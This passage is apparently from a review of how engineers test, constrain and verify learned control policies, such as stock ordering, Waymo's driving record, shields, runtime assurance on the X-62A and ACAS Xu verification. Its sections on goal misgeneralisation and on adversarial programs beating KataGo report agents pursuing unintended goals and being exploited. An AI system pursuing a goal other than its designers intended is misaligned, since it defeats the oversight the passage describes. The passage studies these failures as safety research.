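Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe a system that reorders stock for Tmall, an online shop owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. An ordinary deep RL policy would output the number of items to order. DeepStock's network instead sets a target for total stock, and simple arithmetic does the rest:

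$$\text{order} = \max(\text{target} - \text{stock},\ 0)$$

The network sets the target stock level by choosing a constant and multipliers for four measures of past and forecast demand. Suppose it multiplies forecast daily sales of 50 by 6 and recent daily sales of 40 by 2, sets the other two multipliers to zero, and adds 40. The target is 420, so if 300 items are already in the warehouse or on their way, the system orders 120. A planner can spot an absurd target by comparing it with expected sales.

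The planner still can't tell why the network produced 6 and 2, because the network uses 190 features of the product and its market. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that the network could in principle learn to undo the structure. It receives the current stock as an input, so it could raise the target whenever stock is high, and the target would no longer mean what a planner assumes. Engineers could test for this by changing only the stock input and checking whether the target changes.

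Since October 2025, the system has controlled all of the more than one million product-warehouse combinations that Alibaba manages on Tmall. When Alibaba extended it to most products in April 2025, imported goods spent about one day less in stock and domestic goods about two days less, without running out more often. This comparison is with a simulation of the previous system, so it is less reliable than a controlled trial.

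The Chinese hotel chain's printed table of discounts goes further, because it contains no network. The table gives only a recommended average discount, a figure managers already use, and a conventional optimiser then divides the rooms among types of customer. If 60 rooms are left and the recommended discount is 20 percent, the optimiser might offer 30 rooms at 10 percent off and 30 at 30 percent off. Rawat reports that revenue per available room rose by 11.8 percent in the five pilot hotels, compared with a weighted combination of similar hotels.

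Rawat also describes a system at Meta that bids for advertising space. The existing controller is a formula with about two dozen adjustable parameters. Engineers used reinforcement learning with neural networks to find better values for them, then discarded the networks and kept the formula. In two tests, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion advertisements, performance improved by 0.17 and 0.16 percent. Engineers can calculate every bid from the formula, although they may not know why training produced those values.

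### The cost of readability

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, especially when the inputs have a clear meaning. She reasoned that if many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. Her main examples were predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, so her claim is worth checking on control tasks.

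| Task | More readable policy | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Tree with 769 nodes | Deep Q-network | Equal, both perfect |
| Cart and pole | Tree with 3 nodes | Neural network | Equal, both perfect |
| Half-cheetah | Tree with 9,757 nodes | Neural network | 4 percent lower |
| Stock control, on past data | DeepStock's structured network | Same training method without the structure | Items out of stock on 10.1 percentage points fewer days, and in stock for 6.1 fewer days |

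DeepStock's structure improved performance because it ruled out obvious mistakes early in training, such as placing a large order for a product that was already overstocked. Each version had only ten rounds of tuning, and Xie and colleagues say that more tuning might reduce the advantage. The structure also helped much less with a second training method, which adjusts the policy by calculating directly how each change affects a simulated outcome. With that method, the stock target alone slightly improved the combined score, but adding the demand multipliers made the score slightly worse than with no structure. These differences are small enough to be noise.

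BCOOLER used 9 and 13 percent less energy than rules that engineers could read. This is not strong evidence against Rudin, because people had written those rules by hand and the tests did not include a readable policy trained to save energy. A fair comparison would require as much effort to optimise the readable policy as the opaque one.

Rudin's claim therefore holds up well for small control tasks with meaningful inputs. The half-cheetah result is less encouraging than its 4 percent loss suggests, because nobody could read the whole tree. There is little evidence that a readable policy could match a network at driving from camera images or walking over rough ground. Much of the difficulty in those tasks is turning raw sensor data into meaningful quantities, which the Pong tree did not have to do.

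### Whether explanations help people predict

Accurate explanations do not always help the people who receive them. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people on an agent playing a simple strategy game. Participants saw saliency maps, bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each action, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

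In a 2020 study with 120 people, Madumal, Miller and colleagues tested explanations of how an agent plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants who received causal explanations, such as that the agent builds a barracks because it needs soldiers later, predicted its actions more accurately than those who received other kinds of explanation. The content of an explanation probably matters more than its presence, since a saliency map shows which parts of the input affect the agent's choice, while a causal explanation gives the action's purpose.

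McGrath and colleagues cite another experiment in which moderately strong chess players solved puzzles using saliency maps. Their accuracy and speed depended on how the researchers made the maps. The experiment tested whether the maps helped people play chess, not whether they helped people predict what the program would do.

None of these studies shows whether an explanation would help a plant operator foresee a dangerous action. Most of the participants had little experience with the agents, and the games were harmless. The grandmasters were experts, but they had plenty of time to study each position, which an operator would rarely have.

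### From games to working controllers

Engineers have used readable outputs and tests of behaviour much more than methods for examining a network's internals. BCOOLER's developers, for example, found a serious fault by checking its predictions against engineers' expectations. Physicists have applied Shapley analysis to a network that predicts tearing in a plasma, but that network does not choose actions. No one appears to have published an account of the TCV policy, or of a walking robot's policy, as detailed as the one for the Sokoban agent.

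Part of the reason is that working controllers keep changing. BCOOLER's developers retrained its networks every day, and Alibaba aims to retrain DeepStock every six weeks. Researchers who spent months tracing a circuit in one version might find that the next version computes its answer differently. Engineers can rerun behavioural tests after every update, and DeepStock's order is still the target minus the stock, whatever the new network has learned. Engineers can also refit probes automatically, but they would have to repeat the nudging experiments to confirm that the new network still uses what the probes detect.

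## What testing can establish

Engineers who can't explain a policy's choices can still run it many times and count its failures. How useful that count is depends on how rare the failures are and on whether the policy will later face the same conditions.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a policy has an unknown probability $p$ of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

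$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot climbs 300 staircases without falling, the upper bound on its risk, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3 divided by 300, or 1 percent per staircase, for staircases of that kind. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Road deaths are rare in the US, at 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) uses this rate to calculate how far a driverless fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. The answer is $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

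A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22 percent chance of none. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

The calculation also assumes that the same policy drove every mile. Retraining a network changes its parameters and may change its behaviour in situations that nobody thought to check. Suppose a fleet has driven 270 million miles without a death, but only the last 10 million with its current software. From those 10 million miles alone, the upper bound is 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. The new version is probably much safer than that, but engineers have to infer this from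 what they know about the update. They can count the older miles only if the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

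| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32 percent of them to the police. Without this last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

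Assuming the human crash rates are exact, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is about 79 to 85 percent for injury crashes and 85 to 99 percent for serious ones. The evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15 percent of the time.

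Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, which is still too few to detect a difference in deaths between its cars and human drivers, so it does not publish a separate comparison for deaths. The rule of three cannot be used either, because it requires a record without deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo called its data "unequivocal" in a September 2026 announcement, which is fair for injuries but not for deaths.

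The record also combines many software releases, because splitting it by release would leave too few crashes to analyse. Most of the miles come from recent releases. Waymo does not rely on this record to approve a new release. *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that the company applies before it issues a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The crash record measures the whole service, including the layer that checks each path and the remote staff who advise the cars, so it can't show how safe the learned planner would be alone.

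### What outsiders found

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a scraped undercarriage, so they read every incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard while driverless. Its rate of these crashes was 68 percent lower than human drivers' (interval 60 to 75 percent), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

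The two analyses use very different human benchmarks for San Francisco. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Waymo's figure gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Both analyses still find a large reduction in injury crashes there, 90 percent in Waymo's and about 76 percent in the IIHS study.

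Some outcomes were too rare for the smaller study to compare reliably. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, so its rate could be anywhere from 62 percent lower to 269 percent higher than the human rate. It had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

Teoh and colleagues also point out that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo answers most of this objection by pointing out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

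It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a car "safe". In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College instead compared Waymo with New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. They found that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times as high (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*), but later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. A comparison with professional drivers would still be useful, but Waymo knows of no public data that would support one across a wide range of crashes. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared its cars with recent models driven by people and found that Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

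None of these results applies to other companies. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo because its competitors publish little or no mileage data, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that there is no common standard for measuring their safety claims.

### When the test repeats the training

More miles of driving would narrow Waymo's confidence intervals. But some faults stay hidden however long a test lasts, because the test never includes the situation that exposes them.

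A policy can keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue something other than what its designers wanted, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. Suppose the agent had completed 30,000 new levels without a failure, all with the coin at the end. The rule of three would put its failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but that bound would apply only to levels with the coin in that position.

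The same team found this in other games. In one, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the team made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Interpretability might have revealed these faults earlier, but the evidence is mixed. In 2020 Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI examined an agent that played the same coin game. They identified parts of its network that responded to particular objects, then edited the network to make the agent blind to certain obstacles, which it hit more often as a result. Their causal explanation was successful, but it did not reveal that such an agent might ignore a coin placed elsewhere.

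In 2023, Mini, Turner and colleagues studied a maze agent from Langosco and colleagues' experiments. The agent had been trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner. They found eleven sets of numbers in its network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the agent by changing them. They also found that the agent pursued different goals in different situations. Such a finding could have alerted researchers that the agent might fail when the cheese was elsewhere, but Mini, Turner and colleagues already knew about this failure before their study. Anyone who suspected the problem could have tested for it much more easily by moving the cheese.

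### Opponents that look for mistakes

Ordinary testing also relies on the assumption that nobody chooses the trials to make the policy fail. KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, and reported in 2022 and 2023 that it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs could beat the second program, but it beat KataGo by leading it into positions where KataGo misjudged whether a group of stones was safe. Other leading Go programs had the same weakness.

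KataGo had played millions of games against itself without correcting this weakness, probably because self-play gave neither side an incentive to steer towards such positions. KataGo was strong overall, but its win rate against ordinary opponents is an average over the positions that arise in those games.

In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the weakness, repeatedly training it against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. The first two protected against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91 percent of games against the first defence, 81 percent against the second and 78 percent against the third. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the original one, so even knowing the general type of mistake was not enough to remove it.

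The researchers discovered the weakness by playing against KataGo, not by working out how its network decides. A probe could test whether the network's internal estimate of a group's safety is correct, but only on positions that someone has chosen and labelled. Anyone who had thought to include the dangerous positions could have had KataGo play them instead. Interpretability might help more with fixing the weakness, by identifying the calculation that goes wrong, although there is little evidence of this so far.

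These results matter more for a driverless car than for a tokamak, because a person could deliberately try to confuse the car, whereas the plasma in a tokamak has no intent to exploit its controller's weaknesses.

### Changed conditions and weak comparisons

A policy can also fail because conditions change after the test, a problem called distribution shift. Many researchers use it to explain why data centres rarely use reinforcement learning for service orchestration, which means deciding how many copies of each online service to run and on which machines. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, tested this explanation on three influential learned controllers. They registered nine predictions beforehand that the learned controllers would degrade more than conventional ones when readings arrived late, workloads became more extreme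 or someone slightly falsified the inputs.

Seven of the nine predictions failed, in several cases because the learned controller was compared with a weak conventional one. The clearest example is a system that Rossi and colleagues published in 2019, which adjusts the number and size of a service's copies. They compared it first with the simple controller supplied with its simulator, and then with one that follows the specification of the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, the most widely used orchestration software. Positive numbers in the table mean the learned controller had the lower cost.

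| Condition | Lead over the supplied controller | Lead over the standard controller |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −86 | −32 |
| Readings ten seconds late | +965 | +23 |
| More extreme workloads | −106 | −52 |
| Falsified inputs | −91 | −37 |

When readings arrived late, the supplied controller kept adding copies after they were needed and then removed too many. The standard controller waits five minutes before removing any, which prevents most of these swings. The learned controller's large lead came mainly from the supplied controller's failure.

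Decima, which schedules computing jobs with a deep network, did better, beating a stronger conventional scheduler in all four conditions. Its developers had reported a 21 percent improvement on real machines, but their released code can't reproduce that comparison. Against the best conventional method included in the code, the improvement was 3 percent. Decima also lost to a simple method when the team cut the delay in the readings to a quarter of the main setting, although it won at longer delays. Testing at only one delay would not have shown that the result depended on the delay.

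Whether a controller keeps learning during a test can reverse the result. Rossi and colleagues' controller normally learns while it runs. When Khilji and colleagues switched learning off, its cost in normal conditions tripled, and its large lead when readings arrived late became a large deficit. If engineers test a policy while it is learning and then freeze it for use, they are therefore using a different controller from the one they tested.

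The study shows that a published advantage may depend on the choice of baseline. BCOOLER's savings are more convincing in this respect, because its baseline was a set of rules that Trane had tuned before the tests. The study does not show that learned controllers cope well with real data centres, because its simulators omit much of what happens there, such as programs competing for the same hardware.

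Rossi and colleagues' policy is a table that anyone can read, but that interpretability would not have exposed its misleading lead, because the fault was in the controller they compared it with. Khilji and colleagues found the cause by plotting how many copies each controller ran over time.

An explanation of the network would be more useful for DeepRM, the third controller, which allocates computing resources. Falsified inputs changed its preferred action in about 70 percent of situations but hardly affected its overall performance. The team suspected that many of its actions were nearly equivalent, but an experiment did not support this. Without knowing why DeepRM's performance held up, engineers can't tell when falsified inputs would reduce it.

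### Judging a new policy from old logs

Developers often want to know how a policy would perform before letting it control anything. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from logs that a different policy produced. The simplest method gives more weight to logged episodes in which the old policy happened to act as the new one would:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)G_i$$

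Here $\mu$ is the old policy, $\pi$ is the new one, $N$ is the number of logged episodes and $G_i$ is the return in episode $i$. The fraction compares how likely each policy was to choose the logged action.

This method gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose the old policy chose between two settings with equal probability, while the new one always picks the same setting in a given situation. Each step where the two policies match doubles an episode's weight, and one mismatch reduces it to zero. After 20 steps, only about one episode in a million has any weight, and that weight is about a million. A controller that acts every five minutes reaches 20 steps in less than two hours. Developers can use a learned value function instead, but this can also fail, as it did when Rawat tried to rank pricing policies from logs.

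Logs can also mislead when they omit the reason for an action. Suppose operators slow a pump when they hear it vibrating, but the log does not record the vibration. Slowing a pump halves its risk of failure, from 40 to 20 percent if it is vibrating and from 2 to 1 percent if it is not. The operators slow 90 of 100 vibrating pumps and 90 of the 900 that are not vibrating.

| Action in the log | Vibrating pumps | Sound pumps | Expected failures | Failure rate |
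|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed | 90 | 90 | 18.9 | 10.5% |
| Full speed | 10 | 810 | 20.2 | 2.5% |

In the log, slowing a pump looks four times as dangerous as running it at full speed, although slowing protects every pump. A policy that never slowed a pump would therefore score well in the evaluation but cause more failures in use. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but leave it wrong. Treatment policies learned from hospital records have the same problem, because doctors treat sicker patients differently for reasons that the records may omit.

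There is good evidence that a readable model can expose a false pattern learned from its training data. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A model made of readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients had done better because hospitals gave them more intensive care, so sending them home as low-risk would have been dangerous. The most accurate model was a neural network trained on the same data, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned other false patterns that they could not see.

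The rules revealed the fault only because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. BCOOLER's developers used similar knowledge when they compared its predictions with engineers' expectations, without having to interpret the network. Neither method would help with a relationship that nobody understands yet, such as an unfamiliar cause of instability in a plasma. Researchers would then have to deliberately vary the action on the real system and measure what happens.

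## Constraints, overrides and formal verification

Engineers can't test a policy in every situation, so they usually limit what it can do. Most of these limits work without any explanation of the policy. They require some knowledge of the system the policy controls, such as how hard a car can brake, but that is usually much easier to get.

### A limit on average cost

A constrained decision process adds a cost to the usual states, actions and rewards. At each step the system receives a reward $R_t$ and a cost $C_t$, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The policy has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost within a budget $d$:

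$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d$$

Training algorithms commonly subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward. They raise the multiplier while the average cost is over budget and lower it while the cost is under budget, so designers don't have to guess the size of a fixed penalty.

The budget applies to an average, however, so a policy can meet it and still cause a rare disaster. Suppose a delivery robot may cause an average of 1 unit of damage per trip. One policy scuffs a wall on every trip, causing 1 unit each time. Another makes 9,999 perfect trips and then knocks someone down a staircase, which the designers have scored at 10,000 units. Both policies average 1 unit per trip, so both meet the constraint. Some methods instead limit the average over the worst 1 percent of trips. The second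 policy averages 100 units over those trips and would fail, but a policy whose accidents were sufficiently rare would still pass.

A budget of zero would rule out any accident in theory, but the algorithm has to estimate the accident rate from the trips it has sampled. A policy with no accidents in 10,000 training trips has an estimated rate of zero, but by the rule of three it could still have an accident as often as once every 3,300 trips or so.

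### Shields

A shield checks every action before the system carries it out. If an action could take the system out of the set of safe states, the shield replaces it with a safe one. Some shields instead give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ over the next $h$ steps as

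$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\ \text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

Here $\text{risk}(s',h-1)$ is the lowest probability of an accident that any policy could achieve from the next state $s'$ in the remaining steps. The shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. If every action is too risky, it permits only the safest one. With a threshold of zero, the shield permits an action only if an accident is certain to remain avoidable afterwards.

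A computer calculates these risks from a model of the system without using the policy, so engineers can retrain the policy and keep the same shield. BCOOLER's action filter works similarly, but its model of the plant is itself a set of neural networks.

A threshold above zero gives the policy more freedom. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to cross slippery ground beside lava in a small grid world, with thresholds of 1 and 0.1 percent. The threshold determined how far the shield kept them from the lava. A low threshold can still allow a high total risk, because it applies to each action separately. If a shortcut carries a 1 percent chance of an accident and a safe route is always available, a shield with a 1 percent threshold permits the shortcut every time. An agent that takes it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one accident.

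### Braking in time

A vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a fixed obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its policy chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. If the shield lets the vehicle hold its speed, the vehicle covers another metre before the shield can act again, and then needs 10 metres to stop:

$$v\,\Delta t + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 1 + 10 = 11 \text{ metres}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ the time between decisions and $b$ the braking rate. The shield therefore brakes whenever the gap is below 11 metres. At 11.5 metres, it lets the policy hold the vehicle's speed. A tenth of a second later the gap is 10.5 metres, so the shield brakes and the vehicle stops half a metre short of the obstacle.

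The shield's decision depends on the proposed action as well as the gap. If the policy proposed accelerating at 3 m/s² when the gap was 11.5 metres, the vehicle would need 11.6 metres to stop, so the shield would block the action.

On a wet road, where the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 1 + 16.7 = 17.7 metres to stop. A shield still set for 5 m/s², the correct value for a dry road, does not brake until the gap is below 11 metres, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. Engineers could assume a wet road at all times, but the vehicle would then brake 6.7 metres earlier than necessary on dry days.

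### Handing over to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance extends this idea from single actions to whole controllers. A complex controller, such as a learned policy, normally runs the system. A monitor continuously checks whether a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety, and switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup, so the safety guarantee holds even if the policy's commands are arbitrarily bad.

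Many guardrails provide only part of this. PACMAN's output stage keeps each command within a fixed range but does not predict what the plasma will do next, and Waymo's check on proposed paths is partly learned. Some machines, such as two-legged robots, also lack a simple backup.

Switching abruptly between controllers can be disruptive, especially for a pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system for aircraft that blends the two sets of commands:

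$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The margin $h$ is the closest the aircraft would come to breaking a limit if it started that turn now, and $\beta$ sets how late the system intervenes. The backup supplies 5 percent of the command when $\beta h$ is 3, 37 percent when it is 1, and 100 percent when it is 0.

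The team tested the system in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses for experiments. Over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed out of the forbidden airspace and within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, but the g-force briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The system limited only the g-force it commanded, because the team's simplified model did not include the real aircraft's tendency to overshoot the command.

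Singletary and colleagues reasonably count all 14 tests as successes, because the overshoots were small. But the proof was about the model, and the overshoots show that its guarantee did not fully hold on the aircraft. The system also supervised a human pilot in these tests, not a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied runtime assurance to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

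### Learned pilots on the X-62A

Learned policies have also flown the real aircraft, in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The Air & Space Forces Association's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the policies had learned to dogfight in "billions" of simulations. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added the structural limits before the live dogfights.

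In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the learned pilot at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that the policies were safe. Even if none of the 21 flights needed an intervention, the 95 percent upper bound on the intervention rate would be about 13 percent of flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights did not all test the same system. Human override is also limited at these speeds. If 1,200 miles an hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered those 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, which leaves a safety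 pilot almost no time to notice and correct a bad manoeuvre.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised the X-62A work for using no real sensors and no uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since added a real sensor, and D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that AI agents used its infrared data to fly 27 intercepts over eight flights. Bennet (2026) reports in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* that the aircraft follows AI commands only within limits its users set. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a converted standard F-16, with a human supervising. A count of how often the limits blocked a command or the supervisor had to intervene would be better evidence about the policies than the number of intercepts.

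### Proving properties of a network

Shields and backup controllers act while the system is running, whereas formal verification tries to prove in advance that a network's output has some property for every input in a given range. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones. Its lookup tables took up more than two gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. To replace the tables, they trained 45 small neural networks that together took up less than three megabytes.

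Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories (no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But no number of simulations can rule out a wrong advisory in an untested encounter, because the inputs vary continuously.

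In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. One was that a network never reports "no conflict" in a set of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The verifier searches for a counterexample, here an input from that set for which "no conflict" has the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, the property holds.

The search is difficult because the network has 300 internal nodes. Each calculates a weighted sum $z$ and outputs $\max(0,z)$, so it either passes the sum on or outputs zero. If we fixed which of these every node did, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula, but there are $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$.

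A network with two nodes shows how a verifier can avoid most of this work. Its input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, its output is $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, and engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each node's value lies between 0 and 1, so bounding each node separately proves only that the output is at most 2. The verifier can prove the tighter bound by splitting the problem at zero. If $x \ge 0$, the second node is zero and the output is $x$, which is at most 1. If $x < 0$, the first node is zero and the output is $-x$, which is also at most 1.

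Reluplex splits the problem in this way only as a last resort. It starts from a trial solution in which some nodes' outputs don't match their inputs, and repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits on a node only after correcting that node five times. Splitting on about 10 percent of the nodes often produced bounds that determined how all the others behaved.

Katz and colleagues proved the "directly ahead" property for all 42 networks they tested. They also proved, for 41 networks, that "no conflict" always gets a good score if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This took about four and a half days of computing, and they ran out of time on another four networks. They found a violation of a different property in one network. When the two aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network could advise something other than continuing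 that turn or reporting no conflict.

Another property required that "no conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The verifier correctly found that 35 networks violated this requirement, but the requirement was stricter than necessary. The researchers concluded that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory.

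### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. The best programs now use graphics processors to calculate bounds and split the problem where the bounds are too loose, as in the two-node example.

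The contest also includes much larger networks, one with 138 million parameters. But the properties tested on them are narrower, typically that slightly altering one particular image can't change how the network classifies it. On image classifiers with up to 19 convolutional layers, the best program settled 160 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each. It settled 38 of 60 problems that the organisers chose partly for their difficulty.

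A proof about a single output is also not enough for most controllers. The TCV tokamak policy has about 20 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, and 92 inputs instead of five. A verifier might prove that the policy's voltages stay within some range for a given set of readings. Proving that the plasma never touches the wall would also require a model of the plasma, because the outcome depends on thousands of consecutive actions. The 2026 contest included twelve problems of this kind, which combine a controller with a model of the system it controls and cover every state within set bounds. Three programs settled all twelve, but the systems had only two to six state variables.

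Verifiers can make mistakes too. In the main part of the 2026 contest, the winning program gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the program in fourth place gave 94 such answers. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while a computer on an aircraft rounds its results, so a property proved by only a narrow margin may fail in use. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs, so that others can check their answers.

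### Explaining an intervention

A shield can be as hard to understand as the policy it limits. It is often a table that lists the permitted actions in every state, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls it "a sort of black box" for its users. Rieder and colleagues addressed this in June 2026 by explaining a shield's decisions at three levels.

In their example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator wants to know why the shield blocks the car from holding its speed. A small decision tree first classifies the situation as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. In a critical situation, some actions are safe and others are not. A second tree shows that only braking is safe at distances under 5 metres. The third explanation shows that if the car holds its speed, it will reach position 5, and from there it will hit the obstacle within two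 steps even if it brakes.

The trees are far smaller than the shields. The table gives the number of entries in each shield and the number of nodes in each tree.

| Simulated task | Shield | One tree for the whole shield | Tree for the type of situation | Tree for the actions, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three-lane road, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
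| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Unlike the trees that VIPER extracts from a network, these trees match the shield exactly, so they can't mislead an operator about what it will block. They are small partly because the researchers supplied useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. The researchers measured only the trees' size and have not yet tested whether people understand them. An engineer could work through a tree of 57 nodes, but it may be too much for a driver.

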